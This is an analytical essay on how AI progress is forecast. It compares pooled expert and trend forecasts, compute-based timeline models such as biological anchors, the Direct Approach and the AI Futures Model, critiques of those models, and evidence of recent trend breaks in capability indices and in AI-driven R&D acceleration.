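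The choice of pool should depend on why the forecasts differ. If one is based on the old trend continuing and the other on the new trend continuing, the truth is likely to be near one of them, and the linear pool keeps probability near both. If they are two noisy estimates of the same thing, the most likely value is halfway between them, which is where the logarithmic pool peaks. Neither pool accounts for forecasters having separate evidence, which extremizing is meant to correct.

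### People and models in one tournament

The M competitions offer little evidence on mixing judgment with formulas. The best large experiment on this question is the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, sponsored by IARPA, the US intelligence research agency whose earlier tournaments identified the superforecasters. Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues (2024) report how their system, SAGE, performed from April to November 2019 in *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events*.

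The tournament had 398 questions, on subjects such as exchange rates, flu cases, elections and the price of gasoline in Nairobi. A control group of 538 people forecast without charts or models. The 547 people who used SAGE were randomly assigned to see historical data, historical data plus a model's forecast, or several models whose settings they could adjust. Most of the models were standard formulas that extend a series from its past values. Models were available only for questions with a suitable data series, and charts with model forecasts covered 177 of the 398 questions.

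SAGE then pooled all the forecasts, discarding older ones and giving more weight to people with good records. On questions with a data series, it gave a model as much weight as eight forecasters of average skill. The best version of SAGE had an average Brier score of 0.3065 (on a scale from 0 to 2), compared with 0.3398 for the best method using only the control group. The gain is about 10%, as IARPA's summary of the program also reports, or about an eighth of a standard deviation, which is a small effect by the usual conventions.

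Most of it did not come from pooling people with models. The researchers rebuilt the gain one step at a time:

| Forecasts and method | Improvement over best control method | Share of the total gain |
|---|---|---|
| Control group's forecasts, pooled by SAGE's method | 0.010 | 31% |
| Adding the SAGE group's forecasts | 0.032 | 97% |
| Adding the models' forecasts | 0.033 | 100% |

The biggest step doubled the number of people, so part of that improvement may be unrelated to models, though many of the added people had seen a model's forecast. In a separate analysis of only the questions that the strongest model covered, pools of people who could see model forecasts scored 6% better than pools of people who couldn't, and adding the models' forecasts to the pool improved scores by another 2% to 3%. None of these effects was statistically significant on its own.

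The models added surprisingly little, given that they beat the average person and came close to the best pool of human forecasts. They also did well on different questions from the humans, with a correlation between their scores of only 0.3. They may have added little partly because they made a few terrible forecasts, often because of faulty data. The rules also required them to handle new data sources with only hours of notice, and Benjamin and colleagues caution that the results might not carry over to models tuned to a stable subject. Simplicity helped here too, as the plain average of two standard models slightly outperformed the method that had come second in M4 and clearly beat a neural network.

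The models helped more when there were few human forecasts. The researchers removed forecasters at random and found that accuracy fell less when the pool included models. This could be useful for forecasting AI progress, where an organizer might want forecasts of hundreds of benchmarks but can't ask experts about all of them.

### When judgment makes a model worse

People who are shown a model's forecast can misuse it, a risk that pooling the two forecasts afterwards avoids. In the IARPA experiment, only skilled forecasters benefited. On questions with charts, skilled people who saw a model's forecast scored 0.62 standard deviations better than average, compared with 0.55 for skilled people in the control group. The typical participant with access to a model did slightly worse than the typical control participant, but this may be because the control group used a different website. Letting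 people adjust the models didn't help on the questions with charts, and they rarely did so.

Businesses have much more experience adjusting a model's forecasts by hand. In 2009, Robert Fildes and colleagues published a study of more than 60,000 forecasts at four supply-chain companies, where staff could change a statistical forecast before the company used it. The changes improved accuracy on average at three of the companies. Large changes tended to help, presumably because staff had a good reason for them, such as a planned promotion. Small changes often made the forecast worse. Upward changes were much less likely to help than downward ones and were more often in the wrong direction, which suggests that staff were too optimistic about sales.

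*Hybrid Intelligence Forecasting*, a review of such systems, similarly finds that combining people and machines often improves accuracy. It treats trust and the correlation between their forecasts as important influences on the result. These findings support pooling in general but don't give a number that applies to AI. IARPA's questions were open for 87 days on average, and few concerned anything that doubles several times a year. People may also err in a different direction when forecasting AI. Sales staff adjusted upward too readily, whereas Cotra's upward adjustment of the time horizon trend seems to have been far too small.

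### Pooling forecasts of the time horizon

LEAP's question about the 80% time horizon is one of the few that allow an expert forecast to be compared with a trend forecast. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20, 2026. METR finds that 50% and 80% horizons follow very similar trends, so the same doubling times should apply to both. With 8.4 months left in the year, a seven-month doubling time gives 3.4 hours by the end of the year, as before, and a four-month doubling time gives 1.5 × 2^(8.4/4), or 6.4 hours.

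| Forecast for the end of 2026 | 80% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Trend with a seven-month doubling time | 3.4 hours |
| Trend with a four-month doubling time | 6.4 hours |
| LEAP experts (median) | 3.4 hours |
| LEAP superforecasters (median) | 3.5 hours |
| **Pool of all four, arithmetic mean** | 4.2 hours |
| **Pool of all four, geometric mean** | 4.0 hours |
| **Pool of all four, median** | 3.5 hours |
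| **Pool of the two trends, geometric mean** | 4.7 hours |

The geometric mean suits a quantity that grows by multiples, but the choice of forecasts matters more than the choice of average. If the panelists were only extending the slow trend, the four-way pool counts that trend three times, which lowers the result from 4.7 hours to 4.0. The fast trend has almost no effect on the median.

The type of pool also affects the forecast. Suppose each trend forecast has a standard deviation of 0.3 in the logarithm of the horizon, so the truth is within about 35% of the forecast two times in three. A linear pool of the two trends then has an 80% interval of 2.6 to 8.3 hours and gives a 12% chance that the horizon exceeds eight hours. A logarithmic pool has a narrower interval, 3.2 to 6.9 hours, and gives a 4% chance.

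Eight hours may be close to the actual 80% horizon. METR's official measurement, reported on May 8, was 3.1 hours, but it is more than half a year old. On the new tasks that Kinniment and colleagues introduced in November, the best models' 50% horizon is about one working week, according to Faisal. In the earlier worked example of METR's formula, the 80% horizon was about a fifth of the 50% one, and a fifth of a 40-hour week is eight hours. Naam's work allows another rough estimate. He found that benchmark-based 80% horizons were 33 times the internal figure at OpenAI and 41 times the one at Google. Faisal gives those internal figures as 16 and nine minutes, so the benchmark-based horizons would be about nine and six hours. Naam's estimates convert scores on other benchmarks into time horizons, so they are no substitute for a METR measurement.

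If the right figure is eight hours, the panel was too low by a factor of about 2.3, the four-way pool by a factor of 2, and the fast trend by a factor of 1.25. The pool is then closer than the panel but not as close as the fast trend, as any average must be when the truth is higher than every forecast in it. If only the May measurement counted, the panel would be almost exactly right and the fast trend would be the worst of the four. We therefore can't grade the forecasts strictly until we have an 80% measurement that is clearly comparable with the 1.5-hour starting point. The 2.3-fold error that ErnestScribbler considered possible is larger than the gap between the two trends. It would matter less if it affected the starting point and the result equally, but a change of tasks between them makes that hard to assume.

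The trend forecasts also depend on the date they start from. METR doesn't test every model, and it plots horizons against each model's release date, not the date of the survey. If the model with the 1.5-hour record had come out at the start of February, the trend calculation should begin there, and the two forecasts would rise to 4.4 and 10 hours. The record jumped from 1.5 to 3.1 hours in less than three weeks because METR published a result for a new and much stronger model, not because of three weeks of progress. Anyone pooling trend forecasts should check the release date of the model that holds the latest record, because an error of a few months in the start date can matter as much as the choice of weights.

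### Did the panel add anything to the trend?

Panelists could have matched the seven-month trend without copying it, if they knew about the faster trend and expected it to end. *METR Time Horizons*, which estimated growth at tenfold a year, also predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable fraction of spending on compute and could no longer grow so quickly. A panelist who accepted both claims might well have forecast something near 3.4 hours.

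The panel's answers to another question suggest that it did depart from the trend by predicting slower progress. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when a model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert gave a 50% chance of this by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028, and the median member of the public by 2037. Starting from 1.5 hours in April 2026, task length would reach eight hours in September 2027 if it doubled every seven months, or in February 2027 if it doubled every four.

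The experts' two median forecasts are consistent only if growth slows sharply. Going from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours sometime in 2030 implies a doubling time of 29 to 39 months. The median expert may differ between the two questions, but this can hardly explain such a sharp slowdown. So the panel agreed with the slow trend for 2026 and expected far slower growth afterwards. This expectation added information that no trend line contained. If the rough estimates for this autumn are correct, it also made the forecast worse, because models have already come close to eight hours or passed it.

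Medians also leave out disagreement within the panel. Todd's forecast of six hours, for example, was close to the fast trend. A linear pool of every panelist's full distribution would have kept some probability on values like his. That might not have been enough if few panelists agreed with him, and the published medians don't show how many did.

### Pools of AI timelines

For dates further away, researchers have pooled forecasts without any way to check the result. In January 2023 Epoch AI published a literature review of timelines for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. It covered models and judgmental forecasts, and Epoch AI's staff rated how convincing they found each one. The highest-rated forecasts of each type differed widely. Cotra's model, which estimates the compute needed from comparisons with the human brain and evolution,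 had a median of 2052. A model based on how often research efforts of this kind succeed had a median after 2100. The forecasting group Samotsvety, relying on judgment, gave 2043.

With medians that far apart, the answer depends largely on the weights. Epoch AI's staff had to choose them by judgment because none of the forecasts had a track record on this question. Anyone who adds a model to a panel of experts still has to judge how far to trust the model. The sources also weren't independent, because forecasters who follow AI closely would have known about Cotra's model. The agreement between the forecasts of 2043 and 2052 is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

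Proposals to combine expert judgment, statistical trends and maps of possible scenarios go back to at least 2019. Their rationale is that a set of possible paths is more useful to planners than a single date. This may be true, but forecasts in this form are harder to grade.

Nobody seems to have measured the accuracy of AI forecasts that pool expert judgment with trend lines or scaling laws. Short-range pools could be scored within a year if someone chose the questions, methods and weights in advance, but a convincing result would take many questions. If three methods are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging them reduces the squared error by 13%. It would then take about 110 independent questions before the average could be expected to beat a single method by two standard errors. The 2022 tournament has so far produced four AI results, which were far from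 independent.

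## Models that take inputs from all three traditions

Instead of averaging finished forecasts, a forecaster can build a single model and choose a suitable method for each of its parts. The best-known models of AI timelines all do this in much the same way. Trends supply the cost of the largest training run, the amount of calculation a dollar buys and the gain from better algorithms. Their product is effective compute:

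effective compute = spending × compute per dollar × gain from algorithms

A scaling relation links effective compute to ability, and the modeler has to judge how much ability counts as the milestone. The forecast is the year in which effective compute reaches the amount needed for that ability.

Modelers often measure growth in *orders of magnitude*, or factors of ten. Suppose a milestone requires a million times today's effective compute, which is six orders of magnitude. If effective compute grows by one order of magnitude a year, the milestone is six years away. If it grows by 0.3 orders of magnitude a year, which is about a doubling, the milestone is 20 years away. Getting the requirement wrong by a factor of 100 shifts the date by two years in the first case and by almost seven in the second, so the same error changes the forecast less when effective compute grows faster.

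### Anchors from the brain and from text

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, modeled when someone could afford to train transformative AI. She estimated how much compute the training would require with 2020 algorithms by making comparisons with the human brain and evolution, called *biological anchors*. The resulting probability distribution was wide.

Rose Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* sets out the trends in Cotra's model. Cotra expected a $1 billion training run by 2025. After that, spending would double every two years at first, then grow more slowly up to a ceiling of 1% of GDP. The price of compute would halve every two and a half years, and better algorithms would halve the compute required every two to three and a half years. Together these rates raise effective compute roughly two- to two-and-a-half-fold a year. The model gave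 a 46% chance that the necessary compute would be affordable by 2050. Cotra's own median was 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to 2040.

Developers need more than affordable compute to build a working system. Hadshar reports in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that Cotra expected the model to be too optimistic about the next few years, when a lack of data or testing could still hold developers back. She expected it to be too pessimistic about the distant future, when researchers might have found an entirely different approach.

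Epoch AI's Direct Approach, released in May 2023, kept this structure but used a scaling law in place of the comparison with the brain. A language model's reducible loss indicates how much of its text an observer would have to read to tell it from a human's. The argument is that if this is more than a whole scientific paper, the model could do the work of writing one. The scaling law gives the compute needed to reach that loss, but forecasters still have to judge how long the text must be. With inputs extrapolated from past trends, the median forecast was 2036, though Epoch AI did not present this as its staff's overall view.

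### Tournament forecasts as inputs

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had asked for forecasts of several of the same inputs. Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute could therefore run each model again with the tournament's judgments in place of the modelers' trends. Hadshar gives these results for the Direct Approach:

| | Epoch AI's trends | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
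| Algorithmic progress, orders of magnitude a year | 0.21–0.65 | 0.09–0.2 | 0.15–0.23 |
| Cost of the largest training run | $60 million | $35 million | $60 million |
| Yearly growth in that cost | 34–91% | 6–11% | 6–20% |
| **Median year of transformative AI** | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| **Model's probability by 2070** | 76% | 53% | 65% |
| **Group's own probability by 2070** | not asked | 3.75% | 16% |

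*Costs are for 2023 in the first column and 2024 in the others. Epoch AI's ranges are 80% intervals. The tournament's run from the median 5th percentile to the median 95th.*

A second table in the same post gives Epoch AI's range for algorithmic progress as 0.35–0.75, which would make the disagreement larger. Growth in spending had the biggest effect on the date, followed closely by algorithmic progress.

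In Cotra's model, the superforecasters' inputs cut the chance of affordable compute by 2050 from 46% to about 20% and moved the median from 2050 to about 2090, or about 2080 according to the companion post. In both models, replacing a few trends with judgments delayed the forecast arrival of transformative AI by roughly three to four decades, without changing the assumed compute requirement.

The superforecasters' inputs gave a 35% chance by 2070 in Cotra's model and 53% in the Direct Approach, but they answered 3.75% when asked directly in a survey. Someone who accepts those inputs and answers 3.75% can give the Direct Approach at most a 7% chance of being right, because 7% of 53% is 3.7%. For the experts, the maximum is about 25%.

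Someone could forecast training costs and still consistently reject the models, because such a forecast doesn't imply how much compute a transformative system needs. The tournament's discussions suggest that participants wouldn't have accepted Cotra's assumptions. The definitions also differ. The survey counted AI as transformative only if world GDP grew by more than 15% in a year, while the Direct Approach's criterion is human-level performance on a transformative task. The survey defined AGI as cheap AI that could fully substitute for human labor, and superforecasters gave a higher probability, 13%, to its arrival by 2070.

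But some of the answers contradict each other regardless of any model. Superforecasters gave a 3.75% chance of growth above 15% by 2070 and a 3% chance by 2100, although anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. The experts said 16% and 10%. The survey didn't reward accuracy, so carelessness may be partly to blame. People who forecast the parts of a problem evidently don't always check what the parts imply. A model shows them the implication, but a mismatch between its output and their direct answers can't by itself show whether the inputs, the model or the direct answers were wrong.

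### Which inputs came closer

Later data can at least test the inputs. Epoch AI's estimates of chip prices, training costs and algorithmic progress, which earlier sections described, allow a rough comparison:

| Input | Superforecasters | Modelers | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly gain from algorithms | 1.2- to 1.6-fold | 1.6- to 4.5-fold (Epoch AI) | 2.8-fold |
| Yearly growth in training cost | 6–11% | 34–91% (Epoch AI) | 250% |
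| Time for the price of compute to halve | 4.1 years | 2.5 years (Cotra) | 1.7 years |

The modelers were closer on all three, but they also greatly underestimated how fast training costs would grow and underestimated how fast compute would get cheaper. The superforecasters expected spending on the largest run to double every 8.4 years, from $35 million in 2024 to about $300 million in 2050. If the largest run cost $60 million in 2023 and the cost then grew 3.5-fold a year, that cost passed $300 million by 2025.

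These forecasts extend to 2050 or beyond, so a long stall in spending could still bring the average growth rate down. Epoch AI produced both the Direct Approach and the later estimates. The comparison of algorithms is the least fair, because the tournament asked only about the efficiency of training image classifiers. Superforecasters had been more optimistic than Cotra about algorithms, expecting the compute requirement to halve every 1.6 years rather than every two to three and a half. By 2023, modelers had become so much more optimistic that the superforecasters' forecast looked pessimistic.

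Another model of this period, Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, extended Cotra's structure to include AI's own contribution to research. It originally gave a date of 2040. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), compute and algorithms later both improved faster than the model's inputs implied, and newer data move its median to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

### One run of the AI Futures Model

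The same post introduced the AI Futures Model, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their colleagues at the AI Futures Project built to forecast when AI will automate its own development. Each run starts with forecasts of the leading company's compute and workforce. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for the gain from algorithms, here called *software efficiency*.

The next input is the effective compute required for the first milestone, the *automated coder*, an AI that can replace a project's entire coding staff. In the original version, the forecaster judged what 80% time horizon such an AI would have. The program then extended METR's trend to that horizon and converted the result into effective compute. Kokotajlo initially put the horizon at three years, and Lifland put it at 130 years.

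A simplified calculation shows how much this choice matters. It starts from an 80% horizon of 1.5 hours in April 2026, assumes an initial doubling time of four months, and counts 2,000 working hours in a year:

| Horizon required | Every doubling takes four months | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | October 2029 | July 2028 |
| 3 years | April 2030 | September 2028 |
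| 130 years | February 2032 | February 2029 |

*These dates leave out changes in compute growth and AI's effect on research.*

Going from one year to 130 years adds 28 months if the doublings are steady, but only seven if they get faster. Whether to expect this faster growth, called *superexponential*, is one of the most disputed choices in the model. The real program applies it to effective compute instead of calendar time, but the effect is similar. Kokotajlo found that switching to exponential growth alone delayed the automated coder in his forecast by five years, to 2034.

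Once the requirement is set, the model simulates how AI speeds up research. The share of coding tasks that AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve and reaches 100% at the automated coder level. Faster coding allows more experiments, but experiments also need compute, and the tasks AI can't yet do hold up the rest. The model multiplies the rate of experiments by *research taste*, meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them, to get research effort. Software efficiency S then changes according to

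dS/dt = S^(1 − β) × research effort

where β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. If β is 0.5, quadrupling efficiency halves its growth rate unless research effort doubles. Higher efficiency means more effective compute, which automates more tasks and improves research taste, and the cycle repeats. When AI's research taste matches that of the best human, it no longer needs human researchers.

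The program repeats this many times with different values for the uncertain parameters, and the resulting dates form a probability distribution. In December 2025, Lifland's parameters gave a median of late 2030 for the automated coder. He then moved his "all-things-considered" median to mid-2032, mainly because the model might contain mistakes and didn't account for a shortage of training data. His 10th and 90th percentiles were 2027 and 2085. Kokotajlo also moved the model's date, from 2029 to 2030. He felt that automated coding was less than five years away but distrusted that intuition.

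No formula determines these adjustments, so the published forecast is still a judgment, with a model as its main input. Lifland says his adjustment of the team's previous model's forecast, from late 2028 to 2030, now looks right, but this is a single case, and he judged it before the milestone had arrived.

### New anchors for the automated coder

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead brought their forecasts forward by about a year and a half in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), after switching to METR's revised tasks and adding newly tested models. Kokotajlo shortened his assumed doubling time for the time horizon from 5.5 months to four, and Lifland shortened his from 5.5 to 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo so much that he cut the horizon he required from three years to one.

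The faster doubling time probably mattered more than the lower requirement. In the simplified calculation, shortening the doubling time from 5.5 to four months brings the date forward by 10 to 16 months, while cutting the requirement brings it forward by two to six months. Most of the change seems to have come from the trend data, though choosing which months represent the present trend also takes judgment.

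By August, the team wanted to rely less on time horizons. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gives two reasons: nobody knows which horizon, if any finite one, corresponds to an automated coder, and people disagree strongly about how superexponential the trend is. The team therefore added two alternatives, and each forecaster weighted the three.

The team's preferred anchor is *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means no effect, so a simple version of the method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months for uplift minus 1, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. Growing from 1 to 19 takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, which puts the automated coder in May 2028.

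Raising the required uplift from 20 to 32, the full model's median, adds less than four months to the forecast. The milestone is therefore easier to set than with time horizons, but the starting point is much harder to measure. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thinks is too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff reported a geometric mean of 4 in April. Starting from 1.04 moves Kokotajlo's date to spring 2030. Starting from 4 moves it to May 2027, using the 3.5-month doubling time that the staff surveys suggest after adjusting for an unusually strong model.

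Staff may well exaggerate how much AI helps them. A constant exaggeration would distort the growth rate less than the level, but people's standards for what counts as a speed-up could also change as their tools improve. Kokotajlo chose the slower doubling time partly out of deference to other researchers.

The revenue anchor starts from the observation that the leading AI company's annual revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The forecaster guesses what the leading company's revenue will be when it first gets an automated coder, and the model calculates when capabilities will reach the level that corresponds to that revenue. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that revenue also depends on profit margins and how much compute a company uses to serve customers.

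Kokotajlo's three anchors gave nearly the same date, which made him somewhat more confident. This agreement is weak evidence, because all three anchors rely on the model's forecasts of compute and algorithms and on the same person's guesses. The team admits it may have been subconsciously biased toward parameters that confirmed its views, and Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before choosing his own parameters.

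| Median date for an automated coder | December 2025 | April 2026 | August 2026 | 80% interval in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 2030 | mid-2028 | November 2027 | January 2027 to April 2030 |
| Halstead | not given | not given | January 2029 | January 2027 to January 2050 |
| Lifland | mid-2032 | mid-2030 | January 2030 | June 2027 to October 2070 |

The August dates assume that nothing, such as a government slowdown, keeps AI from progressing as fast as is technically feasible. The earlier forecasts were unclear about this assumption, so a little of the change in dates could come from answering a different question. All three forecasters used the same program, but their medians are up to 26 months apart, and the upper ends of their intervals differ by 40 years. Halstead, for instance, thought that the model's 70% chance by January 2030 was overconfident and lowered it to 60%.

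### METR's eight-parameter model

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, wanted to see whether a much smaller model would give similar results. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) describes one with eight parameters and no time horizons. Its central equation is

dS/dt = (L/(1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

L is the number of human researchers, C is compute, f is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and α and ζ set the returns to labor and compute. People work only on the tasks that AI can't do. If AI does half of the research tasks, the same staff can spend twice as much time on each remaining task, and if it does 99%, a hundred times as much. The share f follows an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of effective compute, C × S.

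Kwa describes the inputs as educated guesses based on other models and on asking around. Kwa assumes that in January 2026 AI could do 25% to 50% of the tasks, software efficiency was growing fivefold a year and compute was growing 2.6-fold a year. Moving from 50% to 73% automation would take a 4.5-fold to 67-fold increase in effective compute. The resulting median date for 99% automation is in 2032, although the note gives mid-2032 in one passage and late 2032 in another.

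The result here also depends heavily on one guess. If effective compute kept growing 13-fold a year (5 × 2.6), going from 37.5% to 99% automation would take three years at the fast end of Kwa's range and more than eight at the slow end. Using the older estimate of 2.8-fold yearly growth in software efficiency, instead of fivefold, would add more than a year and a half in the middle of the range.

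The model still gives a date in the early 2030s under the deliberately conservative assumptions that AI capabilities grow superexponentially only if the inputs do, and that AI never automates the last of the research tasks. An early date therefore doesn't depend on the most disputed part of the AI Futures Model, although the two models share much of their structure and some of their guesses. Kwa would have liked to test his model on data from before 2026 but thinks this is probably not feasible, because AI automated so little research before 2025. For now, nobody can check either model against past data on the effect it was mainly built to study.

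### How much the judged parameters decide

In June 2025 a computational physicist writing under a pseudonym, titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, examined the model behind the AI 2027 scenario, a predecessor of the AI Futures Model. It gave about 40% probability to a superexponential curve in which the first doubling took 4.5 months and each later one took 10% less time. Adding up all the doublings, however many there are, gives

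4.5 months ÷ 0.1 = 45 months

so the time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its value at the start. A Reddit user tested this by starting the simulation at 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. The median date for a superhuman coder was still 2035. The original code treated the 10% as certain, although it was one of the most influential numbers in the model.

titotal also fitted two curves to METR's 11 data points, each with three adjustable numbers. Both matched the data closely, but by 2030 one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. With different arguments about which points to ignore, six curves put a superhuman coder anywhere from less than a year away to never.

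Another complaint was that the presentation made guesses look like measurements. The write-up described fitting a curve to RE-Bench scores to predict when AI would match the best humans, but the simulation used dates that the forecasters had chosen themselves. Lifland replied that the fit had informed those choices, and titotal withdrew a claim that the write-up had left the chosen dates out. A casual reader could still easily have thought that the dates came from the fitted curve.

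The AI Futures Project paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes and answered at length in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. After the team fixed the problems found by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, and made some small improvements of its own, the median date for a superhuman coder under Lifland's parameters moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. One bug that titotal found accounted for nine months of the 27-month delay. The size of the shift supports the charge that the original date was fragile, though a 30% chance is still far too high to ignore.

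The team defended superexponential growth and wished it had given that possibility more weight. It argued that an AI that outperforms people on tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, so the trend has to become vertical at some point. Skills such as planning may also carry over more easily between very long tasks than between short ones. These are reasonable grounds for expecting the curve to bend eventually, but they don't establish that the bend begins at horizons of hours or days, or that each doubling should take 10% less time rather than 3% less. According to METR's note, changing this one parameter in the newer AI Futures Model could move the forecast arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

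In *Analyzing a Critique of the AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thought that titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data. The team's main defense was that the alternative to an imperfect model is intuition alone. Publishing the model let outsiders find errors, which they could hardly have done if the team had given only a date.

The time horizon has since provided a partial test of the disputed superexponential curve. Starting from April 2025, when the scenario came out, the curve implies an 80% horizon of about nine hours in November 2026, before any allowance for AI speeding up research. The old trend, a seven-month doubling time, implies only 1.6 hours. The previous section's rough estimate for this autumn was eight hours, which is much closer to the disputed curve, but a constant doubling time of 3.8 months fits that estimate equally well. The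 disputed curve reaches a horizon of one working year in January 2028, while the 3.8-month trend reaches it in May 2029.

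## What happens to a combined forecast when the trend changes

Suppose the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has been rising by 15 points a year, and a new model scores five points above the trend line. This could be noise, and the next few models will be back on the line. It could be a one-time jump, after which scores grow at the old rate but stay five points, or about four months, ahead of the old trend. Or the slope may have doubled, in which case the gap will be 12.5 points in six months and 20 in a year. On the day the model comes out, nobody can tell from the curve which of these has happened.

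More data makes the estimate of the slope more precise, but slowly. Epoch AI's published intervals imply a standard error of roughly 1.5 points for a single model. With that error, five models spread evenly over six months give a 95% interval for the slope of about ±7 points a year, and nine models over a year narrow it to ±3. Even then, a one-time jump can look like a change in slope. A five-point jump in the middle of the year makes a straight line fitted to that year's data 7.5 points a year steeper, so an unchanged trend of 15 points a year looks like 22.5.

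### The break of 2024

Epoch AI found that the best ECI score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. The analysis covered models released up to December 2025, 20 months after the change. Epoch AI also found that METR's time horizons began growing 40% faster, but dated that change to October 2024.

The April date is odd because the most likely cause, OpenAI's first reasoning models, came out in September. A jump in scores that month may explain the earlier date. The two fitted lines have to meet, so they can't represent a jump, and the best fit bends earlier. With slopes of 8 and 15 points a year, a bend in April puts scores about 3 points above the old line by September. The scores that Epoch AI lists show a gap of about that size. OpenAI's o1-mini reached 136.6 in September, while Google's best model without reasoning, released 12 days later, reached 132.7.

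In April 2026 Epoch AI compared eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola that becomes infinite at a finite date. It fitted each curve to the early data, checked its predictions for the next six months, then added a data point and repeated the process. Two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, predicted best on three of four measures. Reasoning models had a one-time jump, and their slope was two to three times as steep as the other models'.

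This is good evidence of a lasting change, but it leaves the growth rate uncertain, because several upward-bending curves did nearly as well on each measure. The two-line method also benefits from hindsight. In October 2024, a forecaster had only a few reasoning models and couldn't know that they would follow a separate line.

The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives models five attempts to submit working code, without tools, and developers may not have trained for those conditions. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The cause of the acceleration in the other three is only partly clear, because developers began using more reinforcement learning, more compute to run their models and longer written reasoning within the same few months.

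### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provided evidence of another break in the trend. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

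METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other factors had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI, which includes unreleased models. Since October 2025, it has grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval understates the uncertainty, because other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that other companies tune their models more closely to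 benchmarks.

The public ECI also shows a smaller acceleration. Anthropic's best score rose by about 13 points a year from February 2024 to September 2025, then by about 17 points in the year to September 2026, when Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. That is only 1.3 times the earlier pace, although this comparison depends heavily on its start and end points.

Part of the acceleration could be a one-time jump rather than a steeper slope. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that a jump at Mythos, Anthropic's largest model family, with no change in slope could fit the public models alone, but he thinks the internal models rule this out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one matched the data quite well. That is still a substantial acceleration, but it would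 give a lower forecast for a year later than treating the whole acceleration as a change in slope.

The terms of the assessment let Anthropic remove non-public information, so outsiders can't check what METR calls "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it redacted this evidence to avoid helping other developers. METR adds that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to put it together. The 80% is therefore an informed judgment by people who saw more evidence than the public can, and forecasters have to decide how much to trust it.

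### OpenAI's loss record

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) reported the pretraining losses of 13 models the company has trained since GPT-3.5. Pachocki wanted AI companies to use pretraining loss as a basis for shared safety standards, and judged this more important than keeping the data from competitors. Cotra and Denain, working with Tom Cunningham, fitted two connected lines to these losses, excluding an internal OpenAI model. In their fit, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that.

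Both fitted rates are unusual compared with what the 2020 scaling law predicts. Under that law, whose exponent of 0.05 applies to the whole loss, fivefold yearly growth in compute lowers the loss by 8% a year. OpenAI's loss was around 0.9, so the law predicts a fall of about 0.07 a year. To match the fitted rates, compute would have had to grow only 1.6-fold a year before the break and about 45-fold a year after it.

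The loss fell by an average of a little under 0.05 a year over the whole record, though, which is slower than the law predicts. This comparison is rough because the law's exponent comes from general text, while OpenAI measured its losses on its own code. But the record looks at least as much like a catch-up after a long delay as like the start of a permanently faster trend.

The measurements could be part of the problem. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports a concern that the data may not correct for a change in how OpenAI divided text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits it has little test data. The change in tokens could distort the early slope, but it can't have caused a break in 2026.

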